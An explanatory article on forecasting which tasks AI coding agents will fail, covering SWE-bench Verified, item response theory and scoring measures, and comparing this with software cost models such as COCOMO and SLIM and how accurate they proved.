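# Predicting Which Tasks AI Agents Will Fail from Features of the Task

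## What it means for a task to be hard for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read and edit files, look at the results and continue until it judges the job done. Agents fix bugs, browse websites and run machine-learning experiments, but they sometimes fail. Failure prediction means forecasting which tasks an agent will fail from properties of the tasks, such as how long they would take a person, how far they are from familiar work, how many steps they involve and how those steps depend on one another. Software engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, building models that forecast the effort a project will take from ratings of its features. Such work on agents is new. When Krsteski and Meyer (2026) wrote *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, they knew of only one earlier attempt to predict how hard agent tasks are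 without first running agents on them, which was *Agent Psychometrics* by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026).

### One bug report

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its developers keep a public list of bugs. Grosse reported a small one in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checked each new username against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign. In Python's pattern language, the dollar sign marks the end of the text but also allows a single line break just before the end, so Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Grosse proposed replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the true end.

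That report is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading). All 500 come from real bug reports and feature requests in twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's repository (its complete code) as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. The edit must then pass tests that the agent never sees. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of these tests fail on the old code, while others already pass and are there to catch edits that break something else. The tests for this task probably resemble those in Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, which require Django to refuse the name "trailingnewline" with a line break after it and still accept "jean-marc".

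Each task also has a reference solution, often called the gold patch, which is the change the project's developers adopted. Here it replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` on two lines. An agent does not have to reproduce the gold patch, since any edit that passes the tests counts.

The scaffold is the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple one: a loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. The model has one tool for running commands, two for changing files and no network access. Epoch AI also removes the repository's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. The same model can solve far more tasks with a different scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks from the same source, with an early scaffold and 28.3%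 with a better one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether GPT-4 will fail a task without specifying the scaffold.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. A task's success rate is the share of its runs that pass, and a benchmark's success rate is the average over its tasks. A predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that a run will pass.

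### Hard for whom?

The username bug takes a minute to fix if you know about the dollar sign, but could take an afternoon if you don't. Difficulty depends on both the task and who attempts it, and researchers who call a task "hard" may have different solvers in mind.

A "hard" task may mean one that is hard for people. Difficulty is then usually measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. For SWE-bench Verified, software developers estimated these times. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the tasks are labelled "under 15 minutes" and another 52% "15 minutes to an hour". People also differ in how long they take, though. When the evaluation organisation METR had engineers fix four of the bugs labelled under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to prove much, and nobody recorded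 how well the engineers knew the code.

People who call a task hard may mean that it is hard for one particular agent, which is what matters to someone who has that agent and a job for it. An agent's failures and successes can have causes that no other agent shares. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed runs only because they could not operate the tools in their scaffold. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received only the username bug's identification number in the benchmark and wrote out the substance of the report and the reference solution, including line numbers, so the task hardly tests that model's debugging.

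Or they may mean that a task is hard for agents in general, so that most of them fail it. In mid-2025, Brand and Denain counted 85 tasks, out of the 500, that none of the five top-scoring agents had solved. Benchmark designers usually want to predict this kind of difficulty, and the statistical model below is built to capture it. This kind of difficulty depends on which agents are in the pool, and the pool keeps changing.

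### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Raw success rates are awkward as a measure of difficulty. If only strong agents have attempted a task, it will look easy. Item response theory (IRT), a method that test designers developed for school and university exams, deals with this by estimating the solvers and the tasks together. In its simplest form each agent has one number, its ability, each task has one number, its difficulty, and

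P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Each unit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Researchers can't observe either number directly, so they use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of passes and failures. Many cells in the table may be empty because few agents have tried every task. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to all of them would leave every predicted chance of success the same, and researchers have to choose where zero falls on the scale. Krsteski and Meyer, whose data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, set the average ability to zero.

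Two of their tasks are also Django bugs. Task 11451, about a needless database query when somebody logs in without a username, has a fitted difficulty of −2.35. Task 14725, which calls for a new option in Django, has a fitted difficulty of +2.58. The formula gives the following chances of success for an average agent and a stronger one on these two tasks and on an invented task of difficulty 0.

| Task | Difficulty | Agent with ability 0 | Agent with ability 2 |
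|---|---|---|---|
| Django 11451 | −2.35 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Invented task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Django 14725 | +2.58 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

For the average agent on Django 14725, ability minus difficulty is −2.58, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(2.58)), or about 0.07. Krsteski and Meyer observed success rates of 0.718 on the easier Django task and 0.090 on the harder one. These rates can differ from the column for the average agent because they combine the results of weak and strong agents.

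Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold. This lets them estimate how well a model will do in a scaffold it has not been tested with, provided that the data include both in other pairings.

The simple formula makes the strong assumption that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. If Django 14725 is harder than Django 11451 for one agent, it must be harder for all of them, because the formula gives each task a single difficulty number. The assumption fails for an agent that has memorised the answer to a hard task, or one that is good at databases but bad at web forms. The fitted number therefore describes difficulty for agents in general and only approximates it for any single agent.

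Another, less obvious flaw is that the fit uses only passes and failures, so anything that makes agents fail is counted as difficulty. According to Krsteski and Meyer, this includes whether the task is feasible, how strict the grading is, how familiar the material is, and noise. Both Django tasks in the table are examples. The hidden tests for 14725 require a parameter named exactly `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. Task 11451 probably looks easier than it is, since OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2 could produce the fix from memory when given a fragment of the bug report.

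Such faults are common, and careful screening has not eliminated them. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of the remaining tasks were bad, which now looks low. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs each, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark even if every other task is sound. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation too: its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of those faults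 make tasks look too easy, because tests that check too little accept incomplete fixes.

This makes failures harder to predict. Anthropic advises people who build evaluations that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent incapable. A predictor given only the bug report is unlikely to anticipate that a hidden test will require a name the report never mentions. It will be wrong about such a task even if it correctly estimates how difficult the programming is.

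### Before, during and after a run

Failure prediction, as the term is used here, relies only on what is known before a run starts. Other evidence of difficulty comes later. Signs of trouble can appear during the run, and some training methods use them constantly, choosing each new exercise according to how the model is doing. The outcome, the number of steps and the time taken are known only after the run ends.

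The information available for predicting whether an agent will fail depends on who is making the prediction. Ge and colleagues rank the problem statement as the most widely available source, followed by the state of the repository, the tests, and the reference solution. A benchmark designer may have all four. Someone who wants an agent to fix a live bug has the first two at best, because nobody has fixed the bug yet. A predictor that depends on the size of the reference solution may therefore work well for the designer but be useless for a live bug.

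One reason to predict a task's difficulty is that measuring it is expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, and measuring difficulty takes many agents or many runs. Krsteski and Meyer give an example of 100 tasks with ten runs each. At 100,000 tokens a run (a token is a word or part of one), the agents would read about 100 million tokens, while computing the features for their predictor would take about 4 million. That is a 25-fold saving in tokens, not counting the earlier runs on other tasks that were needed to train the predictor.

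An average success rate also hides how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time might pass every task four times in five, or it might pass four-fifths of the tasks every time and never pass the rest. Retrying after a failure helps only in the first case. Someone deciding whether to give the agent a particular task, and how closely to check the result, needs to know how reliably it does that task. This matters more when the agent has to succeed repeatedly. Anthropic calculates that a 75% chance of success per run gives only about a 42% chance of three successes in a row.

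### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a predictor has rated five tasks for one agent. The agent then attempts each task once, and later ten more times. The figures are invented.

| Task | Predicted chance of success | Single run | Success rate over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | pass | 0.9 |
| B | 0.75 | fail | 0.5 |
| C | 0.60 | pass | 0.8 |
| D | 0.40 | fail | 0.1 |
| E | 0.20 | fail | 0.3 |

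The most common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. The single runs gave two passes and three failures, which makes six pairs. The predictor ranked the pass above the failure in every pair except C and B, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every prediction in the table by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the predictions would then be far too low. When runs by many agents are pooled, a predictor can also get a good AUC by using only information about which agents are strong, and none about the tasks.

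Rank correlation compares two orderings of the tasks. The predicted order from easiest to hardest is A, B, C, D, E, and the order by success rate over ten runs is A, C, B, E, D. Four tasks differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

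Neither score means much if the predictor is tested on the same results it was fitted to. The IRT model of Krsteski and Meyer reaches an AUC of 0.937, but on results used to fit it, so the figure shows how well the formula describes known results. Held-out testing leaves some tasks out of the fitting and scores the predictor only on those. With five tasks, one could fit on A to D, predict E, and repeat until each task had been held out once. Ge and colleagues do the same with fifths of a benchmark. Both Ge and colleagues and Krsteski and Meyer also use a stricter version, which holds out an entire benchmark. A predictor that has only learned that bugs from one project tend to be easy may still do well when the held-out tasks come from that project, but this pattern doesn't help it on a benchmark that was left out of the fitting.

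## How software cost models turned project features into effort estimates

A software cost model is a formula that turns facts about a planned project into an estimate of the work it will take, usually in person-months. In COCOMO II, a widely used model whose equations are all public, a person-month is 152 hours of one person's time.

Managers had good reason to want such formulas. In *A General Empirical Solution to the Macro Software Sizing and Estimating Problem*, Putnam (1978) wrote that software commonly cost several times its budget and sometimes took twice as long as planned to become usable. Putnam, who later founded the estimating company QSM, recalled in the company's *Roots Run Deep* what a general, his superior in the US Army's Corps of Engineers, had told him. The general said that the number of cubic yards of concrete in a dam gave him a rough idea of its cost and schedule,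 but that the computer staff talked about bits and bytes and had no comparable number.

In the article *Software Engineering Economics*, which shares its title with a 1981 book, Boehm described some alternatives to cost models. A firm could ask experts or look up what a similar project had cost. It could also set its estimate to match the money available or the price that would win the contract, but Boehm called these last two methods unacceptable. Budgeting was the main use of the models. Boehm, Abts and Chulani, in *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches*, add that managers also used them to compare staffing plans and to judge whether better tools would pay for themselves.

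A cost model estimates how much work a project will take if the team finishes it, not how likely the team is to fail. *Bayesian analysis of empirical software engineering cost models* (Chulani, Boehm and Steece, 1999) notes that modellers had fitted almost all such models to completed projects. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) cites surveys from 2000 to 2006 in which organisations cancelled 15% to 23% of their projects. A cancelled project has no final effort figure to fit, so these models can show that a job is large but cannot give a probability of failure.

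### The first formulas

Serious work on cost models began in 1965, when the Systems Development Corporation studied 104 attributes of 169 software projects. According to Boehm and Valerdi, estimating effort by adding up a fixed number of person-months for each attribute worked badly. In such a sum, high complexity adds the same amount of work to a small program as to a huge one.

Modellers did better when they multiplied the program's size by a rate that depended on its complexity. In the 1965 data, a project more complex than 80% of the others needed about 7 person-months per 1,000 instructions, so a program of 10,000 instructions would need about 70. But nobody had an objective way to tell whether a project belonged at the 80% mark or the 60% mark, and choosing the 60% mark cut the estimate roughly in half. Some organisations found that complex projects went faster than simple ones, because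 they gave the complex ones to their best people.

Boehm and Valerdi use such experience to derive a rule for where a feature belongs in the formula. A feature with a local effect, such as one more line of code, adds to the size. A requirement that affects the whole system, such as security, multiplies the effort. A feature that matters more in large projects than in small ones belongs in the exponent.

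Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, had this form when it appeared in the 1981 book:

effort = A × size^B × (product of the effort multipliers)

Here A is a constant, and size is in thousands of lines of code. Boehm sorted projects into three classes, called organic, semidetached and embedded, and gave each class its own exponent B. Embedded projects, which had to meet rigid requirements, had the highest exponent, 1.20. Doubling the length of an embedded program therefore multiplied the estimated effort by 2^1.20, or about 2.3.

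Putnam's model, SLIM, started from the number of people at work at each point in a project. In several hundred medium and large projects, Putnam had seen staffing rise, peak and tail off along a curve known as the Rayleigh curve. Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate for an Application*, combined the curve with productivity data to get

size = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

where K is the effort over the software's whole life in person-years, t is the development time in years and C stands for the state of the developers' technology. Development accounts for 40% of K. Putnam's example is a system of 98,475 program statements with C at 10,040. Solving for K with a two-year schedule gives 59 person-years, of which development takes 23.6. The shortest schedule that Putnam thought feasible was 1.81 years, and the same system then needs 35.4 person-years of development. Finishing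 ten weeks sooner therefore raises the effort by half.

SLIM combines the effects of tools, methods and working environment in a single constant, C, which a firm can estimate from its past projects or from a questionnaire. COCOMO rates each feature separately, so it is the better guide to how much effort novelty or complexity was supposed to add.

### The COCOMO II equations

By the 1990s the 1981 model no longer fitted the way people built software. Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, explain that it suited custom programs written to a fixed specification and had trouble with business software, object-oriented software and programs assembled from existing parts. Their replacement, COCOMO II, has separate versions for different stages of planning. The most detailed one is for projects whose overall design is settled. The USC Center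 for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), from the University of Southern California, gives its equations:

effort = A × size^E × (product of 17 effort multipliers)

E = B + 0.01 × (sum of 5 scale factors)

In the 2000 version, A is 2.94 and B is 0.91. The exponent depends on five ratings instead of the three project classes: precedentedness (how familiar the kind of product is), flexibility of the requirements, architecture and risk resolution, team cohesion, and the maturity of the organisation's working methods.

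When E is above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the effort. The manual gives two main reasons. A larger team has more people who must keep one another informed, and a larger product has more parts that developers must fit together and test. E is 0.91 with the best rating on all five scale factors and 1.226 with the worst. A program of 100,000 lines takes 194 person-months at the lower exponent and 832 at the higher.

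The effort multipliers cover the product, the computers it runs on, the people who build it and the conditions they work in. An ordinary, or "nominal", rating has the value 1.00 and leaves the effort estimate unchanged. A "high" rating for required reliability has the value 1.10, which adds 10% to the estimate.

### From a judgement to a number

A rater picks a level for each feature by comparing the project with written descriptions, then looks up the value for that level. These are the values for four of the 22 features.

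| Feature | Very low | Low | Nominal | High | Very high | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness (scale factor) | 6.20 | 4.96 | 3.72 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.00 |
| Architecture and risk resolution (scale factor) | 7.07 | 5.65 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| Product complexity (multiplier) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.74 |
| Analyst capability (multiplier) | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.71 | none |

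COCOMO II measures novelty mainly through a rating called precedentedness, which runs from "very low" (thoroughly unprecedented) to "extra high" (thoroughly familiar). The rater considers how well the organisation understands the product's goals, how much experience it has with related systems, whether new hardware is being developed at the same time, and how much the product needs new algorithms. The rating therefore mixes how new the work is to the organisation with how new the product itself is. Separate multipliers cover the team's experience with the type of application, the computer platform, and the programming language and tools.

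The manual describes each level of product complexity in five areas, including control, calculation, data management and the user interface. For control, the levels range from "very low" for straight-line code with a few simple branches to "extra high" for code that schedules several resources while their priorities keep changing. The rater chooses the areas that matter for the product and takes what the manual calls a "subjective weighted average" of their ratings.

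No rating counts the dependencies between a program's parts. Architecture and risk resolution comes closest, because a sound architecture settles early how the parts will fit together. But this rating measures how well the team has prepared, so a program with many interlocking parts can still get a good rating if its designers have done this work. The rating depends on how much of the schedule goes to architecture (5% for "very low", 40% for "extra high"), how uncertain the main design requirements still are, and how many critical risks remain. Some of the complexity descriptions also involve dependencies. For example, "highly coupled" data structures count as "extra high".

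### A project of 100,000 lines

If every rating is nominal, the five scale factors are 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68, which add up to 18.97, and all the multipliers are 1. The exponent is then 0.91 + 0.1897 = 1.0997, and the effort is 2.94 × 100^1.0997, or about 465 person-months. The manual's separate schedule formula converts this to about 18 people working for 26 months.

If the product is instead thoroughly unprecedented, the value for precedentedness rises from 3.72 to 6.20, the exponent rises to 1.1245, and the estimated effort increases by 12% to 522 person-months. The table shows the effects of this change and two others, each made separately, for programs of three sizes.

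| Ratings | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominal | 37 | 465 | 5,854 |
| Precedentedness very low | 39 | 522 | 6,948 |
| Architecture and risk resolution very low | 39 | 530 | 7,118 |
| Product complexity very high | 50 | 624 | 7,844 |

Very high complexity adds 34% to estimated effort at every program size because it is a multiplier. Lack of precedent raises the exponent on size, so it adds 6% for the smallest program and 19% for the largest.

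Small changes in the exponent E can noticeably change the estimate. The manual's introductory example, also an "average" project of 100,000 lines, uses 1.15 and gives an estimate of 587 person-months, 26% more than with the nominal ratings. The 1.15 may be left over from the 1997 version of the model, whose nominal ratings produce an exponent of 1.153.

Size has a much larger effect than any single rating. A tenfold increase in length multiplies the effort by 12.6. Product complexity has the widest range of the 17 multipliers, but raising it from its lowest level to its highest multiplies the effort by only 2.4, about the same as making the program 2.2 times as long. Some practitioners concluded that lines of code alone would predict effort as well as the whole set of ratings. This opinion was common but had seldom been checked before *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016)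 tested it.

Together, the ratings can still change an estimate substantially. For eight projects that the manual lists to illustrate another calculation, the combined multipliers run from 0.49 to 5.05, a tenfold range. Their sizes run from 3,600 to 980,000 lines, a 272-fold range. Size dominates the estimates mostly because it varies so much. Among programs of equal length, the ratings would account for all the differences in estimated effort.

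After size, the people on the project affect the estimate most. The 100,000-line project takes 885 person-months if the analysts and programmers are both at the 15th percentile of their professions, and 251 if both are at the 90th. Item response theory also combines a property of the task with the ability of the solver. It subtracts one from the other where COCOMO II multiplies, but the difference is smaller than it looks because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

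### Where the weights came from

Taking logarithms also makes the model easy to fit, because it turns the effort equation into a sum with one unknown weight for each feature. Ordinary regression can then find the weights that best match past projects. *Calibrating the COCOMO II Post-Architecture model* (Clark, Devnani-Chulani and Boehm, 1998) uses data from 83 projects to fit 22 features, which is fewer than four projects per feature.

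Some of the regression results were implausible. For example, software designed for reuse in many products appeared to cost less to write than software for a single use, although the extra design, documentation and testing should make it more expensive. Boehm and colleagues note that such data generally cover few projects, that records are incomplete, that firms define their measurements differently, and that features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For the 1997 version, the modellers therefore set each weight by a fixed mix of 90% expert opinion and 10% regression.

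They collected expert opinion with the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s. Each expert gives an estimate alone, sees the others' answers and then estimates again, which usually brings the answers closer together. The Center for Systems and Software Engineering at the University of Southern California (USC-CSSE, 2013) recommends a method for building such models in which the experts give their estimates before anyone gathers project data.

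For the 2000 version, the modellers had data from 161 projects and replaced the fixed mix with Bayesian statistics, which gives more weight to whichever source is more certain. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the experts put a multiplier at 1.20, give or take 0.05, while the estimate from the project data is 1.00, give or take 0.10. Weight is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the experts' estimate, with half the margin, gets four times the weight. The result is (4 × 1.20 + 1.00) / 5 = 1.16. If the experts disagree and the data are consistent, the result moves towards the data.

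The new weights differed considerably from the old ones. "Very low" precedentedness adds about 8% to the effort estimate for the nominal 100,000-line project with the 1997 values, and 12% with the 2000 values. The nominal estimate changed less, from 495 person-months to 465. An overall estimate can stay fairly stable even when the weight given to a particular feature changes.

An organisation can also calibrate the model to its own past projects. The simplest way is to change only A. For each of at least five finished projects, the estimator divides the actual effort by the effort the model gives without A. The geometric mean of these ratios becomes the new A. In the manual's example, data from eight projects lower A from 2.94 to 2.62. This reduces every future estimate by 11% but doesn't change the relative importance of the features.

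### Measuring size before the code exists

The most important input to COCOMO II is the number of lines of code, which nobody knows until the code is written. Boehm and Valerdi list "prospectiveness" among their criteria for a good cost model, meaning that it should avoid information that becomes available only when the project is complete. The size of a benchmark task's reference solution also fails this criterion, because it is known only after someone has solved the task.

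Early in a project, size can be uncertain by a factor of four in either direction. Boehm and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven teams built a product from the same loose specification, which asked for a "friendly user interface" without defining one. The finished programs differed in size and effort. If a program planned at 100,000 lines grows to 400,000, the nominal estimate rises from 465 person-months to 2,137. Adjusting the novelty rating could not compensate for an error that large.

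One remedy is to ask the designers to estimate the size. In Putnam's example, team members gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest size for each of a system's eleven functions. For one function, these were 850, 1,425 and 2,925 statements. Putnam took a weighted average that counted the most likely size four times, (850 + 4 × 1,425 + 2,925) / 6 = 1,579, and added up the averages for all eleven functions.

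Allan Albrecht of IBM found a way to measure size from a description of what the software should do. According to InformIT's *Function Points*, he published the method in 1979, and a users' group formed in 1986 to standardise the counting. *Software Function, Source Lines of Code, and Development Effort Prediction* (1983) defines function points as a weighted sum based on the data a program takes in and produces. The analyst lists these items, grades each as low, average or high in complexity, and adds up the weights. Here is the count for an invented program that keeps a club's membership records, with the weights from the COCOMO II manual.

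| Item | Number | Complexity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms for entering data | 3 | average | 4 | 12 |
| Reports | 2 | average | 5 | 10 |
| Simple look-ups | 2 | low | 3 | 6 |
| Files the program maintains | 2 | low | 7 | 14 |
| Files shared with another system | 1 | low | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 47 |

The complexity grades follow rules, so they leave less to personal judgement than COCOMO II's rating of product complexity. For example, a form counts as average if it has 5 to 15 data fields and uses two of the program's files.

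Albrecht's full method then adjusts the total for 14 characteristics of the application, each of which can change it by at most 5%. COCOMO II leaves out this step because its developers had found that reuse, one of the 14, affects effort by more than 5%. It converts the unadjusted points into lines of code using the average number of lines per point for each programming language. With nominal ratings, the club's program comes to about 2,500 lines and 8 person-months in Java, at 53 lines per point, or about 6,000 lines and 21 person-months in C, at 128 lines per point. USC-CSSE's *COCOMO III Workshop Outbrief* (2018) uses the same kind of conversion to estimate 610 person-months for a larger nominal project with 2,415 function points, or 128,000 lines of Java.

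An estimator can count function points from a reasonably clear statement of requirements, long before any code exists. Boehm and Valerdi found that they work well for business software, which tends to have simple internal logic, but less well for scientific software and real-time control. A program that simulates tomorrow's weather from a few measurements has few inputs and outputs, so it gets few points however difficult the calculation is.

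## How accurate the cost models proved to be

Researchers usually test a cost model on projects that are already finished. They enter each project's features, compare the estimate with the effort the project really took, and express the gap as a share of the actual effort:

relative error = |actual − estimate| / actual

If a project took 100 person-months, estimates of 70 and 130 both have a relative error of 30%. The mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE) is the average of this error over all projects. Many studies also report PRED(25), the share of projects whose estimates fall within 25% of the actual effort. Four projects with errors of 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% have an MMRE of 40% and a PRED(25) of 50%.

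### Tests on finished projects

In *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, Kemerer (1986) ran four models on 15 projects from one consulting firm. The programs were mostly business systems written in COBOL and averaged about 200,000 lines. The models were COCOMO, SLIM, Albrecht's function-point formula and ESTIMACS, a commercial model that does not need a line count.

| Model | Needs lines of code? | Mean relative error |
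|---|---|---|
| ESTIMACS | no | 85% |
| Function points | no | 103% |
| COCOMO | yes | 584% |
| SLIM | yes | 772% |

The COCOMO figure is for the most accurate of the versions Kemerer ran. Arnuphaptrairong (2016) reprints that version's estimates project by project. All 15 were too high, and none came within 25% of the actual effort. The worst was 4,249 person-months for a project that took 116. Without that project, the mean error would be 371%. The median error was 300%, so the estimate for the middle project was four times the actual effort.

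Kemerer thought ESTIMACS and function points probably did better because their developers had worked with business software too. Boehm and colleagues later cited this test when they explained why COCOMO needed replacing.

*Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models* (Toka and Turetken, 2013) found smaller errors in newer models. Toka and Turetken tested the models on 51 projects from an international repository, all fairly small. They filled in as many of each model's inputs as the records allowed and set the rest to nominal.

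| Model | Inputs taken from the records | Mean error, effort | Mean error, duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | 11 of 27 | 74% | 91% |
| SEER-SEM | 30 of 50 | 36% | 81% |
| SLIM | 7 of 11 | 41% | 84% |
| TruePlanning | 15 of 40 | 34% | 99% |

Toka and Turetken considered even these errors too large for practical use, and the figures exclude five of the original 56 projects, which had errors above 500%. If all five were that far off under COCOMO II, including them would raise its mean error for effort from 74% to at least 112%. However, more than half of COCOMO II's inputs were left at nominal, so the test made little use of its ratings. That can't fully explain why it came last, because TruePlanning was given an even smaller share of its inputs and did best.

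### Why MMRE favours low estimates

Part of the reason may be the error measure. An estimate can't sensibly be less than zero, so an underestimate never has a relative error above 100%, while an overestimate can have an error of any size. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, give the example of two estimates that are both wrong by 90 units. A project that was estimated at 100 and took 10 has an error of 900%, while one that was estimated at 10 and took 100 has an error of 90%. Someone who estimated zero for every project would have an MMRE of 100%, lower than that of three of the four models in Kemerer's test.

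This rewards an estimator for giving low estimates. Suppose two projects look identical in advance, but one will take 10 person-months and the other 40. The estimator has to give both the same figure.

| Estimate for each | Error on the first | Error on the second | MMRE | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | 20 |
| 25 | 150% | 37.5% | 94% | 50 |
| 40 | 300% | 0% | 150% | 80 |

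The two projects will take 50 person-months in all, so an estimate of 25 for each gives the right total budget. An estimate of 10 for each gets a better MMRE but provides less than half of what the firm needs.

In Toka and Turetken's test, COCOMO II tended to estimate too high and the other three models too low. Some of the gap between COCOMO II's MMRE of 74% and the other models' 34 to 41% may therefore come from the way MMRE treats overestimates and underestimates, rather than from a difference in accuracy.

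Shepperd and MacDonell proposed averaging the errors in units of effort, without dividing by the actual effort, and comparing the result with random guessing. A guess gives each project the actual effort of another project, drawn at random from the same data. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives a stable average error for guessing, and then

Standardised Accuracy = 1 − (model's mean absolute error / mean absolute error of guessing)

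A score of 100% is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse than guessing.

They reanalysed three published studies, all co-written by Shepperd. One had compared a regression formula with estimates by analogy, which are based on the effort that similar past projects took. On a set of telecommunications projects, analogy had an MMRE of 39% and regression 86%, so the original study favoured analogy. But the mean absolute error was 136 for analogy, 125 for regression and 269 for guessing. The Standardised Accuracy of analogy was therefore 1 − 136/269, or about 49.5%, slightly below the 53.7% for regression, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. In another of the studies, both methods did worse than guessing, with Standardised Accuracy scores of −17% and −3%. This had gone unnoticed because the original study compared the methods only with each other.

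### Calibration and transfer

Most of COCOMO's error in Kemerer's test came from a single wrong constant, so the size of the error is a poor measure of how well the model's features distinguished one project from another. On a geometric average, its estimates were 4.7 times the actual effort, either because the firm worked much faster than COCOMO assumed or because it counted lines or months differently. Dividing all 15 estimates by 4.7, the simplest local calibration, reduces the mean error from 584% to 89% and the median from 300% to 46%, and brings four of the estimates within 25% of the actual effort. These figures somewhat overstate the calibrated model's accuracy, because the correction was calculated from the same projects used to test it.

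Kemerer calibrated each model by fitting a straight line from its estimates to the actual efforts. SLIM, which had the largest errors before calibration, then fit best, accounting for 88% of the variation in effort. Much of that fit probably depends on one project that took 1,107 person-months, more than three times the effort of any other. A model can thus distinguish large projects from small ones well even when all its estimates are far too high, just as a predictor of agent failure can have a good AUC and badly wrong probabilities.

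The US Air Force had already commissioned a broader comparison. In *An Evaluation of Software Cost Estimating Models*, Thibodeau (1981) tested nine models on 45 projects from three organisations and found that calibration affected accuracy more than the model's form did. The most accurate models had an average error of about 25% within one organisation, but a model this accurate on one data set could be wrong by nearly 100% on another. Thibodeau calibrated the models on the test projects themselves, so errors on new projects would be larger. The models were good enough for setting aside funds early on, but not for comparing designs, judging bids or managing a project.

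Function points also need calibration, because someone has to decide how many hours each point takes. Arnuphaptrairong applied several published rates to the same 13 student projects. The mean error was 1,747% at 16.8 hours per point and 189% at 2.2 hours per point.

A firm with few finished projects may have to borrow data from others. *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1999) tested whether this works, using 206 business projects from 26 Finnish companies, including 63 from a bank. The researchers fitted some models to the bank's projects and others to the remaining companies' projects, then used both kinds to estimate bank projects held out from the fitting. The bank's own data gave no significant advantage. The largest gap was for a method that copied the figure from the single most similar project, with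 a median error of 48% using the bank's data and 61% using the other companies' data.

Conditions were unusually favourable, though. All 26 companies recorded their projects with the same tool and definitions, and the people who ran the database contacted them to check the entries. The bank's projects also resembled the others in purpose and in the computers they ran on. Kemerer's firm, by contrast, was using models from quite different settings. According to Shepperd and MacDonell, a 2007 review by Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos found seven relevant studies. Local data gave better estimates in four of them and made no significant difference in the other three. Borrowed data can therefore work, but a firm cannot be sure that it will until it has some finished projects of its own to check against.

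### Errors in the size

Kemerer counted the lines of code in finished programs, so the errors in that test come from the formulas and the ratings. An estimator at the start of a project also has to guess the size. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines, with nominal ratings throughout, takes 600 person-months. COCOMO II gives these estimates for different sizes the estimator might enter.

| Size entered | Estimate in person-months | Relative error |
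|---|---|---|
| 50,000 lines | 217 | 64% |
| 100,000 lines (correct) | 465 | 22% |
| 130,000 lines | 621 | 3% |

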